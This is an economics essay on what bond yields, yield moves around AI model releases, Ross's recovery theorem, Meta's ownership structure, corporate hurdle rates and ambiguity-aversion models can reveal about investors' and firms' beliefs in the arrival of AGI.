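A rise in the probability of AGI lowers the bond's price and raises its yield if k is below 1, and does the opposite if k is above 1. Interest rates are therefore evidence about k as well as p.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if people expect either aligned AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year or unaligned AI that causes human extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer, or to die. Stock prices are harder to interpret, because growth might raise them while extinction would make stocks worthless.

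The simplest version of the argument uses the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + g/σ,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience and includes the risk of extinction, g is consumption growth, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

The data support the predicted direction but suggest a smaller response. Chow and colleagues compared professional forecasts of ten-year growth for 89 countries with ten-year real rates. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, depending on the specification, and by 0.53 on average. At that average, a jump in growth from 1% to 30% would add about 15 points to the real rate, instead of the 29 points that a one-for-one response would add, although nobody has data on growth near 30%. Changes in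 expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes.

The latest version of the paper, from June 2026, keeps the main argument. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it reports that medium-term real rates are positively correlated with both expected and realized growth across countries. It also acknowledges that greater uncertainty about growth can lower rates, because people save more as a precaution. An appendix covers other exceptions, such as when a steady supply of new goods keeps extra spending valuable, or when people care mainly about how much they consume relative to others. Precautionary saving can offset much of the upward pressure on rates. In Wachter and Wachter's investment model, the riskless rate rises by only half a point, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*.

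In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He concluded that markets do not confidently expect 30% growth in the next five or ten years, and perhaps not in the next 20. He also said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether markets expected 5% growth.

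The qualification about confidence is important, because the 31% rate assumes that everyone is certain of explosive growth. Suppose instead that AGI has probability p of arriving before a 30-year bond matures. The bond's price cannot fall by more than the fraction p, even if a dollar is worth nothing after AGI. Spread over 30 years, the largest possible rise in the annual yield is

−ln(1 − p) / 30.

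A 20% chance that AGI makes money nearly worthless within 30 years could add up to 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year real rate, and a 50% chance could add up to 2.3 points. If the rate would have been 2% without any prospect of AGI, a rate of 2.75% would be consistent with about a 20% chance of this outcome. The rate is therefore evidence against near-certainty but not against a substantial minority chance. Shorter bonds are more informative about early arrival because a 20% chance within ten years could add up to 2.2 points to the ten-year yield.

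Interest rates have risen since that interview, but it is hard to say how much of the rise is due to AI. *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that the ten-year Treasury yield, which includes expected inflation, reached 5.34% at the start of October, its highest since 2002. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations, and considered inflation and government deficits more important. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, argues that deficits are the main cause, because yields barely moved when AI stocks fell sharply in November. But in mid-October the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points in a day despite high inflation figures. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, links this fall to an AI scare.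 These episodes cover only a few days of trading, which is too little evidence to settle how much AI has raised yields.

Capex may also be raising rates. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that in August, inflation-adjusted borrowing costs reached their highest level in more than a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) finds that data center investment pushes rates up, but that lower housing investment offsets the effect for now. An analyst who treats high rates as independent confirmation of the belief inferred from capex may be counting the same spending twice.

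### Bond yields around model releases

Studying yield changes around AI news avoids some of these problems, because deficits and housing investment rarely change on the day of a model release. The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose government bonds because the payments do not depend directly on AI, so price changes should mainly reflect changes in M. A stock price could also move because investors revised their profit forecasts.

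They estimated the average change in yields on each trading day around a release, then added up the changes over windows of 15 and 30 trading days on either side. To see how often chance would produce changes as large, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates, keeping the number of dates in each year the same.

Long-term yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted at least six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell. The declines typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

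The evidence is stronger for the 15-day window than for the 30-day window. After a correction for testing many maturities, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect) was 0.039 for the 15-day window and 0.132 for the 30-day window. A second test, which compares the release dates with yields from earlier or later periods, gave p-values of 0.080 and 0.150.

Andrews and Farboodi then used forecasts on the website Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases, with a corrected p-value of 0.007 in the shorter window, but did not change significantly around the other 13.

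The sample is still small. One of the dates, the release of GPT-4 and Claude 1 in March 2023, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. The result holds when any single date is removed, at least at some horizons, but removing certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* likewise finds that long-term yields have tended to fall around major AI news.

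In the two-state formula, the yield falls when AGI becomes more likely only if k is above 1, as Chen's model assumes. A small change in belief could produce such a fall. With a k of 3.2 and an initial 20% chance of AGI within ten years, raising that chance by about 0.7 percentage points would lower the ten-year yield by 0.1 percentage points. This calculation assumes that a release changes only the probability of AGI, but a release might also change what investors expect AGI to do.

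Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the result using a standard model in which a single investor represents the whole economy. With relative risk aversion of 2, the average release would have to lower expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lower the annual chance of extinction or post-scarcity by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these reductions would total 1.5 and 2.9 points, respectively. They find these numbers surprisingly large. A change in the chance of extinction or post-scarcity also cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary long-term Treasuries rose in price relative to inflation-protected ones, and that ratio does not depend on those states, where M is zero.

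They then consider three explanations for why yields might fall even though investors expect faster growth. The first is displacement: wealth may shift toward people who own risky assets, and the people who price safe bonds may end up consuming less. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the riskless rate falls to near zero. This supports a k above 1 for bondholders, but not necessarily for the owners of AI companies.

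Ricardo Caballero instead argues that AI makes wealthy households richer, they save much of the gain, and their demand for safe assets pushes yields down. That could raise the value of a future dollar both with and without AGI, so we could infer little about k from the lower yields. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi find limited support for this explanation, because the cost of insuring US debt against default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

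None of the three explains why yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Those releases may not have been bad news overall. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. Another complication is that Daniel Björkegren, building on an earlier version of the study, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models whose weights anyone can download.

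People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same decline in yields. The first version of the paper covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) interpreted its results as a "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, since AI news moves the prices of bonds that have no direct connection to AI. Their evidence supports that conclusion better than any particular value of k.

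### Ross's recovery theorem

If prices alone could reveal k, none of these interpretations would be necessary. The economist Stephen Ross argued in *The Recovery Theorem* (2015) that under certain conditions they can. Suppose the economy moves among a fixed set of states, and a(i, j) is the price in state i of a claim that pays $1 next period if the economy moves to state j. Ross assumes that

a(i, j) = δ × p(i, j) × h(j)/h(i),

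where p(i, j) is the real-world probability of the move, h is the value of a dollar in each state, and δ is a constant discount for time. The probabilities of all moves from a given state must add up to 1. Dividing both sides by h(j) and summing over j therefore gives

Σⱼ a(i, j)/h(j) = δ/h(i).

The values of 1/h form an eigenvector of the matrix of prices, with eigenvalue δ. If the economy can eventually get from any state to any other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one eigenvector, up to scale, has all positive entries. The prices then determine h and δ, so the observer can solve for every probability.

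Jaroslav Borovička, Lars Peter Hansen and José Scheinkman showed in *Misspecified Recovery* (2016) why Ross's method generally fails. M usually contains another factor, which reflects permanent changes in the economy's prospects. Ross's assumption sets this factor to 1. If it varies, the method absorbs it into the probabilities and recovers a distorted belief. Many standard asset-pricing models contain such a factor, and evidence from stock and bond returns suggests it varies substantially.

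AGI could be an unusually large permanent change. Suppose consumption is flat until AGI arrives and then grows by 10% a year forever. Investors have relative risk aversion of 1 and a discount factor δ of 0.98, and the true chance of arrival is 20% a year. Before AGI, a claim to $1 next year if AGI has still not arrived costs 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.784. After AGI, a claim to a certain $1 next year costs 0.98/1.1 = 0.891, which is below 0.98 because investors expect to be richer by then.

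Ross's method attributes all of the second discount to time, so it puts the chance that AGI does not arrive at 0.784/0.891, or 88%, and the chance that it does at 12% instead of the true 20%. If the true chance were 5%, the same calculation would put the chance of no arrival above 100%, and the method would have no valid solution. The example also violates the theorem's condition that the economy can return to any earlier state, because AGI never goes away once it arrives.

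An observer would also need the prices. Ross estimated them for the US stock market from S&P 500 options with many strike prices and maturities, but no comparable market exists for claims on AGI.

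## Whose risk tolerance a corporate investment expresses

A company has no single utility function. Its capital spending reflects the risk tolerance of the people who control the decision and the rules they use to approve projects. Executives and directors decide whether to build a data center, and at some companies a founder can outvote everyone else. Even if an analyst knew exactly how much investors value a dollar with and without AGI, the analyst would know only the shareholders' attitude to risk.

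### Shareholders, managers and founders

A hyperscaler that builds for AGI takes two risks. AGI might not arrive while the capacity lasts, or it might arrive and a competitor might make most of the money from it. An investor who owns shares in all the competitors loses little in the second case, because one holding gains much of what another loses. Economists call this second risk idiosyncratic, meaning specific to one firm. Diversified shareholders want managers to ignore it and consider only risks to the whole market, which risk-neutral probabilities already reflect.

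Managers have more reason to worry about idiosyncratic risk. Much of their wealth may be in the company's shares, and they could lose their jobs if a large investment failed, particularly at an AI lab that could go bankrupt after a mistimed purchase. They usually can't offset this risk by betting against their own company's stock.

A founder with voting control may have even more wealth in one company, but the other shareholders cannot remove them. Founders may also want things that other shareholders do not, such as a larger company or a place in history, and they pay only part of the cost of pursuing them.

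### Control and ownership at Meta

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. According to Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg held 99.8% of the Class B shares in April 2026. His holdings came to about 13.5% of all shares but 60.8% of the votes. The investment manager BlackRock had about 6% of the shares and 2.8% of the votes.

In May, a proposal to end this structure won 26.5% of shareholder votes cast for or against it, based on the counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). *Meta AGM Results*, from the newsletter Mr. CorpGov, puts support at 85.2% when Zuckerberg's shares are excluded. The vote was not about AI spending, so it doesn't show that outside shareholders want less capex. Even if they did, they could not force Zuckerberg to cut it.

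Meta changed its share structure again in October, announcing a new Class C stock with no votes. Meta can issue it to make acquisitions, recruit AI researchers or raise cash without diluting Zuckerberg's control (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*). Zuckerberg could also sell Class C shares and keep his votes, which Gioino (2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*) connects to a potential $12 billion bill from a proposed California wealth tax. The board's deal requires him to stay for eight years (Barrett, 2026, *Zuckerberg strikes deal with Meta’s board to stay in California*). In November, Rijo (2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*) put his share of the votes at 60.6%.

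Zuckerberg's fear of losing control was probably not limiting Meta's spending before October. The company could have raised about $700 billion in equity before he lost his majority, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). That would pay for about five years of capex at the 2026 rate. The new shares could have more effect on his attitude to risk. If he sells some and invests the money elsewhere, he will have less to lose if a data center fails but the same power to build one. Meta's capex could then rise without anyone there becoming more confident about AGI.

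The effect of a founder's concentrated wealth depends on the size of the investment relative to the company. Suppose diversified shareholders value a dollar equally with and without AGI, so they would buy the capacity in the running example at a probability of 11.8%. A founder whose entire wealth is in the company, and whose relative risk aversion is 2, would require a probability of at least

(40/340) × (1 + 300/V),

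where V is the company's value before the purchase, in the same units as the cost of 100. The formula assumes that V does not itself depend on AGI.

Meta was worth about $1.5 trillion in May, almost 11 times its forecast capex for 2026. That makes V about 1,070 and the founder's threshold 15%. If the founder instead commits to five years of spending at that rate, all of it dependent on whether AGI arrives, the threshold rises to 28%.

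A personal desire to build AI has the opposite effect. Zuckerberg bears about 13.5 cents of each dollar that Meta loses. If having the capacity were worth 1 to him apart from any profit, he would accept a company loss of up to 7.4 to get it. For a risk-neutral founder, that benefit lowers the break-even probability from 11.8% to 9.6%.

### Evidence that managers' own exposure affects investment

Panousi and Papanikolaou (2012), in *Investment, Idiosyncratic Risk, and Ownership*, tested whether firms invest less when idiosyncratic risk rises, and whether the effect is stronger when managers own more of the firm. In their model, a manager who owns a fraction s of the firm chooses capital of

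K = [μ / (2R + sAσ²)]²,

where μ is the average productivity of capital, R is one plus the riskless interest rate, A is the manager's risk aversion and σ² is the variance of the firm-specific shock. Diversified shareholders would choose (μ/2R)², as if the risk term were zero. If that term is one-fifth of R, for example, the manager invests 17% less than the shareholders want.

The 2011 working paper used 104,646 annual observations of US public companies from 1970 to 2005, excluding financial firms, utilities and government-regulated industries. Panousi and Papanikolaou measured idiosyncratic risk by the variation in weekly stock returns that market and industry returns did not explain. They related each firm's investment to its risk in the previous year, controlling for cash flow, size, debt, stock returns and Tobin's Q, which is the firm's market value divided by the cost of replacing its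 capital. A one-standard-deviation rise in risk was associated with a fall of 1 to 1.75 percentage points in annual investment as a share of existing capital, a large drop relative to the average of about 10%.

The effect was concentrated in firms whose officers owned a lot of the stock:

| | Fifth of firms with the lowest officer ownership | Fifth with the highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median ownership by officers | 0.06% | 17.4% |
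| Average annual investment, as a share of capital | 9% | 12% |
| Fall when risk rises by one standard deviation | 0.05 to 0.4 points | 1.5 to 2 points |

The fall in the low-ownership group was not statistically significant. The p-value for the difference in sensitivity between the groups ranged from 0.022 to 0.066, depending on the controls.

A firm's investment opportunities could affect both its risk and its spending, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that one causes the other. Panousi and Papanikolaou therefore also predicted risk from how concentrated a firm's sales were among a few customers, and found a larger effect. This test is valid only if customer concentration affects investment through risk alone, which they acknowledge is harder to defend.

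The results for executive pay support this explanation. Stock options let executives share in gains without sharing in losses, so options should make a cautious manager more willing to take risks. At firms whose executives' options gained most from volatility, higher risk did not significantly reduce investment. High officer ownership also made no difference at firms where institutions held much of the stock, perhaps because large investors monitor managers more closely.

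Zuckerberg's 13.5% stake is closer to the high-ownership group than to the low one, but Meta is unlike most firms in that group, which tended to be small. Meta's institutional investors also cannot outvote him, however closely they monitor him. Meta pays its other executives mainly in restricted stock units, shares they receive if they stay, which expose them to losses as well as gains. The study's results apply better to the risk that a competitor wins the AI market than to the risk, shared by every hyperscaler, that AGI does not arrive.

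### Hurdle rates

Most large firms decide whether to approve a project by comparing its expected return with a hurdle rate, the minimum annual return they demand. Their managers rarely calculate anyone's utility. For a project as risky as the firm's existing business, textbooks recommend a hurdle rate equal to the firm's cost of capital, the average return that its lenders and shareholders require. A firm that sets a higher rate turns down some projects that would benefit its shareholders.

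*Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) measures how far companies depart from this advice. The research team read 74,000 paragraphs from conference calls with analysts and investors between 2002 and 2021, and recorded each hurdle rate and cost of capital that managers stated. The sample covers about 2,500 large firms in 20 countries. In 2014, for example, Intuit stated a cost of capital of 9 to 9.5% and a hurdle rate of 15%.

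When firms clearly included all overhead in their project forecasts, hurdle rates averaged 11.5%, about 3 points above the 8.4% average of firms' own estimates of their cost of capital. The overall average hurdle rate was 15.7%, but that figure exaggerates the gap because many firms leave some overhead, such as headquarters costs, out of their forecasts and raise the hurdle rate to compensate. Gormsen and Huber's *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment* (2025) also reports an average gap of 3 points, in a larger sample of about 3,000 firms. The gap is wider at firms with little competition, financial constraints or high idiosyncratic risk, so it may partly reflect the managerial caution that Panousi and Papanikolaou studied.

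In the running example, suppose 400 and 60 are the present values, at 10%, of 644 and 97 received in year five. A 15% hurdle rate reduces them to about 320 and 48. The break-even probability rises from 11.8% to

(100 − 48) / (320 − 48) = 19%.

| Hurdle rate | Value with AGI | Value without AGI | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.4% | 430 | 65 | 9.7% |
| 10% | 400 | 60 | 11.8% |
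| 11.5% | 374 | 56 | 13.8% |
| 15% | 320 | 48 | 19.1% |
| 20% | 259 | 39 | 27.8% |

At the average cost of capital, the firm would buy if it thought the probability of AGI was at least 9.7%. At the average hurdle rate, with overhead included, that threshold would be 13.8%. A high hurdle rate affects distant payoffs more. If the payoffs arrived in year ten instead of year five, but had the same present values at a 10% discount rate, a 15% hurdle rate would raise the break-even probability to 28%.

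An analyst who uses a company's stated hurdle rate also has to check what it covers. If a 15% rate compensates for overhead left out of the forecasts, and the analyst has already subtracted overhead from the 400 and 60, applying the full 15% counts overhead twice. Most analysts won't have a stated rate to use, since managers gave one in only about 1% of the calls.

Hurdle rates also follow financial markets slowly. On average, a change in a firm's cost of capital had no effect on its hurdle rate within two years. After three to four years, a one-point rise in the cost of capital came with a rise of only 0.25 points in the hurdle rate, and the ratio approached one-to-one only over periods longer than ten years. Firms knew that their cost of capital had changed, because they revised their estimates of it much more often than their hurdle rates. Many managers told analysts that a stable hurdle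 rate keeps them disciplined and prevents them from expanding the company for its own sake.

Hurdle rates seem to affect investment decisions. When the gap between a firm's hurdle rate and its cost of capital widened by one point, its investment rate fell by 0.8 points over the following year.

The slow adjustment matters in 2026 because bond yields have risen. If a company's cost of capital goes from 10% to 11%, an analyst who assumes that its hurdle rate has risen equally will raise their estimate of the break-even probability from 11.8% to 13.1%. If the company still uses 10%, its own threshold is still 11.8%, and the analyst who sees it keep investing may wrongly conclude that it has become more confident about AGI.

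### Which way the errors run

An analyst who assumes a company maximizes value for diversified shareholders will make different errors depending on how the company actually makes decisions. The table uses the running example, with the founder cases based on Meta's size and ownership.

| How the company really decides | Analyst's minimum belief | Company's real minimum | Analyst's estimate is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
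| A founder with all their wealth in the company commits to five years of spending | 11.8% | 28% | Too low |
| A founder values having the capacity at 1, apart from profit | 11.8% | 9.6% | Too high |
| Managers worry about firm-specific risk | 11.8% | Above 11.8% | Too low |
| The company uses a 15% hurdle rate | 11.8% | 19% | Too low |
| The cost of capital rises to 11%, but the hurdle rate stays at 10% | 13.1% | 11.8% | Too high |
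| The cost of capital falls to 9%, but the hurdle rate stays at 10% | 10.5% | 11.8% | Too low |

Managerial overconfidence could make the inferred probability of AGI too high, because executives who overrate their own projects will invest at a lower probability. A high hurdle rate may partly correct for this.

For a company without a controlling founder, the estimate is probably too low, since managerial caution and high hurdle rates both discourage investment. The direction of the error is less clear at Meta. Suppose Zuckerberg wanted a 15% return and put the probability of AGI at 11.8%. Capacity that cost 100 would then be worth 80 to the company, and his share of the shortfall would be 2.7. He would still approve the purchase if having the capacity were worth at least that much to him personally. On Meta's 2026 capex of about $140 billion, 2.7% is $3.8 billion, or roughly 2% of the value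 of his stake in May. An outside analyst has no good way to rule out a personal preference of that size.

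## Decisions when probabilities are unknown

An executive who approves a data center may have no single probability of AGI in mind. One forecaster might tell the board 5% and another 30%, and the directors may see no good reason to choose either figure or the average. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the decision maker knows the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty or ambiguity. Savage's theory treats risk and uncertainty alike, because anyone who satisfies his postulates chooses as if they assigned a single probability to each event. If executives don't choose this way, the single belief an analyst hopes to infer from capex may not exist.

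### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices that no single probability can explain. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Offered $100 for drawing a red ball, most people choose the known urn, and they choose it again if the prize is for black. The first choice implies that the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is below 50%, and the second implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

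His better-known example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, which suggests they think red is more likely than black. They also prefer bet 4 to bet 3. Bets 3 and 4 are bets 1 and 2 with the same prize added for yellow, so this choice suggests they think black is more likely than red. The value of money cannot explain the conflict, even if a dollar is worth more when the ball is red.

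Ellsberg tried the bets on leading decision theorists. Some, including Savage, kept to their choices after seeing that those choices violated Savage's postulates. A minority preferred to bet on the urn with unknown contents, a preference Ellsberg considered no less reasonable. He concluded that there is "no way to infer meaningful probabilities" from choices like these.

### Two decision rules

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that the decision maker considers a set C of probability distributions. They value each option f at its lowest expected utility across the set, then choose the option with the highest value:

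V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

Someone who thinks the unknown urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls would treat a bet on either color as having a 40% chance of winning, so they would choose the known urn both times. Under the central axiom, uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. A mixture can be a hedge. For example, tossing a fair coin to decide which color to bet on gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

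Suppose the firm in the running example considers every probability of AGI from 5% to 30% and values money linearly. At probability p, buying the capacity is worth 340p − 40, which is −23 at 5%, 19.5 at the midpoint (17.5%), and 62 at 30%. The firm declines to buy if it judges by the worst case. An observer who assumed the firm had a single probability in mind would conclude that it was below 11.8%, although nearly three-quarters of the firm's range is above that figure.

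Few firms are likely to ignore everything but the worst case. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, allow for milder caution:

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])].

The decision maker calculates the expected utility of f under each candidate distribution π, applies the function φ to each result, and averages the transformed values using weights μ. If φ is linear, the candidates merge into one average distribution, as in Savage's theory. If φ is concave, a bad result under one candidate counts for more than an equally good result under another, so the decision maker is averse to ambiguity. A convenient form is φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α, where a higher α means more aversion.

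In the table, the firm gives equal weight to 5% and 30%. The last column shows the single belief at which a firm indifferent to ambiguity would value the purchase as much as this firm does.

| Ambiguity aversion, α | Value of buying | Decision | Equivalent single belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 19.5 | Buy | 17.5% |
| 0.01 | 10.7 | Buy | 14.9% |
| 0.02 | 3.3 | Buy | 12.7% |
| 0.05 | −9.4 | Decline | 9.0% |
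| 0.1 | −16.1 | Decline | 7.0% |
| Infinite (maxmin) | −23 | Decline | 5.0% |

All six firms have the same beliefs, and an observer who ignored ambiguity would think they disagreed about AGI.

Klibanoff and colleagues think the main advantage of their model is that it separates beliefs from caution. Under maxmin, a wide set C might mean that the firm knows little, or that it knows more but is very cautious. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a complete record of preferences determines C, but this doesn't show whether C is wide because of limited knowledge or caution.

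The smooth model makes its separation by assuming that people have preferences over bets on which candidate is correct, such as bets on which expert is best informed. I doubt anyone could settle such a bet about AGI, because AGI arriving by 2032 would be consistent with a prior chance of 5% or 30%. Larry Epstein has also challenged the model with thought experiments based on Ellsberg's. The reply, *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, argues that the model handles them without difficulty.

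### When caution favors investing

So far, staying out has cost the firm nothing. Suppose instead that the firm loses 100 if it has not built when AGI arrives, perhaps because its customers move to a rival. Staying out is then worth −100p, or −30 in the worst case. Buying is still worth −23 in its own worst case, so the firm buys. It judges buying as if the chance of AGI were 5% and staying out as if the chance were 30%.

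The result depends on how the firm frames the choice. A finance department might look only at the difference the purchase makes, which is 440p − 40. This is −18 in the worst case, so the department would reject the project. Under a rule from Truman Bewley, the firm also would not buy, because it makes a change only if the change is better under every probability in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines the two rules, using one set of probabilities for both. A choice is "objectively rational" if it passes Bewley's test and "subjectively rational" if it passes the maxmin test. Here, buying passes only the maxmin test.

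A firm that used the midpoint would also buy here, and by a wider margin, so caution is not the reason for the purchase. Caution can cause a purchase only if the value of staying out depends more on the unknown probability than the value of buying does. With these payoffs, the loss from staying out would have to exceed 340.

Suppose a firm thinks the probability of AGI is between 1% and 5%, and would lose 900 if AGI arrived after it had stayed out. At the midpoint of 3%, the expected value is −29.8 for buying and −27 for staying out, so a firm indifferent to ambiguity stays out. An ambiguity-averse firm, which compares worst cases, buys because the worst case is −36.6 for buying and −45 for staying out. Ambiguity aversion therefore has no fixed effect on investment, and an analyst can't correct for it without estimating what the firm would lose by staying out.

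Fulghieri and Dicks, in *Ambiguity, Disagreement, and Allocation of Control in Firms*, show that ambiguity aversion by itself also creates disagreement between a company's insiders and its outside shareholders, who hold different portfolios. Suppose both think the probability of AGI could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, and staying out costs the company nothing. An insider with no other exposure to AGI rejects the capacity because its worst-case expected payoff is −23. A shareholder who would lose 400 on other investments if AGI arrived wants the company to buy, because the shareholder's worst case is −58 with the capacity and −120 without it.

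### Investing now or waiting

Most firms can postpone an investment as well as reject it. *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) studies a firm that can build a factory now or wait to see how the market develops. The firm judges each plan by its worst case and cannot recover the cost of the factory after building it.

To adapt their two-period example, suppose the capacity earns 30 this year and then either 370 next year with AGI, which has probability p, or 30 without it. The firm can pay 100 now, or wait and pay 100 next year only if AGI arrives. Without discounting, building now is worth 340p − 40 and waiting is worth 270p. A firm sure that p is 60% builds now, because that is worth 164 and waiting is worth 162. A firm that considers any p from 50% to 70% possible, and judges each option by its worst case, waits, because at 50% building now is worth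 130 and waiting is worth 135. Ambiguity delays the investment and cuts the value the firm places on the opportunity from 164 to 135.

Ordinary risk, meaning a wider spread of profits around the same average, also encourages waiting, but it raises the value of the opportunity because a firm that waits can avoid the bad outcome. An observer who sees only the delay cannot tell whether ordinary risk or unknown probabilities caused it.

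In the continuous-time version, profits start at π a year, with expected growth μ and volatility σ. At a discount rate of ρ, the completed factory is worth π/(ρ − μ). An ambiguity-averse firm replaces μ with μ − κσ, where κ measures how much it doubts its forecast. If profits start at 10, the discount rate is 10%, growth is 4% and volatility is 20%, the factory is worth 167. With κ at 0.1, the worst-case growth rate is 2% and the value falls to 125. Raising the discount rate to 12% would have the same effect, so ambiguity aversion could explain some of the gap that Gormsen and Huber found between hurdle rates and the cost of capital.

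Ambiguity can also speed up investment. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004) gives the example of a project that costs 145 and is worth 100 today. Its value rises or falls by half in each of the next two periods, and the investor multiplies payoffs by 0.2 for each period of delay. After one rise the project is worth 150, so investing gains 5. A second rise would increase that gain to 80. An investor who puts the chance of a second rise at 50% values waiting at 0.2 × 0.5 × 80 = 8, and waits. One who thinks the chance could be as low as 25% values waiting at 4, and invests.

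The difference is that this investor receives a known value when they invest, so ambiguity reduces only the value of waiting. If the payoff remains ambiguous after the investment, the investor may delay. A data center that will depend on future AI demand fits the second case better. One already leased to a customer for many years at a fixed price is closer to the first, if the customer can be trusted to pay.

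Izhakian and Yermack's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options* found that executives held their own stock options longer when the stock was more volatile but tended to exercise them earlier when ambiguity was high. This fits the known-payoff case if they sell the shares at once, but the same people might decide differently about a data center.

### Boards that disagree

A board can face ambiguity even if each director has a single probability estimate. *Ambiguity and the Corporation* (Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak, 2017) models a board whose directors have the same information and utility function but disagree about the odds. The board maximizes a fixed-weight average of the directors' expected utilities. It decides whether to invest and then, after learning more, whether to continue or abandon the project.

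Suppose two directors have equal weight, and the board can sell the capacity for 85 after seeing next year's AI models.

| | Chance the models disappoint | Chance of AGI if they impress | Chance of AGI if they disappoint | Overall chance of AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First director | 10% | 15% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Second director | 90% | 13% | 13% | 13% |

Both directors' overall probabilities exceed the break-even probability of 11.8%. If the board could commit to keeping the capacity, the first director would value it at 105.9 and the second at 104.2, so both would vote to pay 100. But if the models disappoint, the first director will value the capacity at 60 and the second at 104.2. The average of these values is 82.1, so the board will sell for 85.

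The second director expects disappointing models and foresees the sale, so she values the investment at 86.9 today. The first director now values it at 108.4. Their average valuation is 97.7, and the board declines the investment. An observer would infer a belief below 11.8%, which neither director holds.

Garlappi and colleagues find that trading usually reduces this underinvestment. If directors can buy one another out, the one with the highest valuation takes over and invests, sometimes too much. Such underinvestment seems less likely at Meta, where one person controls the vote. The same three researchers later modeled voting in *Group-Managed Real Options* (2022) and found that disagreement delays investment. They also found that no median member can represent the group, so an analyst can't model a divided board as one moderate director.

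Thakor and Whited, in *Shareholder-manager disagreement and corporate investment*, find that companies invest less when a proxy for disagreement between shareholders and managers is higher, after controlling for Tobin's Q. The direction matches, but they do not measure disagreement between directors.

### What an observer can recover

Even when a firm has no single belief, its purchase can still limit the probabilities it considers. The limits depend on its decision rule:

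| How the firm decides | What buying shows |
| --- | --- |
| It has one probability | The probability is at least 11.8% |
| It judges by the worst case | The lowest probability is at least 11.8% |
| It judges by the best case | The highest probability is at least 11.8% |
| It judges by the worst case and loses 100 by staying out | 340 × lowest + 100 × highest is at least 40 |

In the last row, a firm would buy even if it thought the chance of AGI could be zero, provided it also thought the chance could be 40%. These ranges describe the firm's own uncertainty. An analyst may also compute an interval for a firm that has one exact belief, but that interval measures only the analyst's uncertainty.

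A fuller record of the firm's demand for assets could separate its attitudes from its beliefs. Polemarchakis and colleagues do this partly with an asset whose payoffs have the same probabilities under every candidate distribution. Suppose one candidate gives AGI a 5% chance, strong ordinary demand 45% and weak demand 50%, while another gives them 30%, 20% and 50%. Capacity that pays 400 if either AGI or strong ordinary demand occurs has a 50% chance of paying under both candidates. The firm's choice between this capacity and a safe asset therefore depends only on its attitude to risk.

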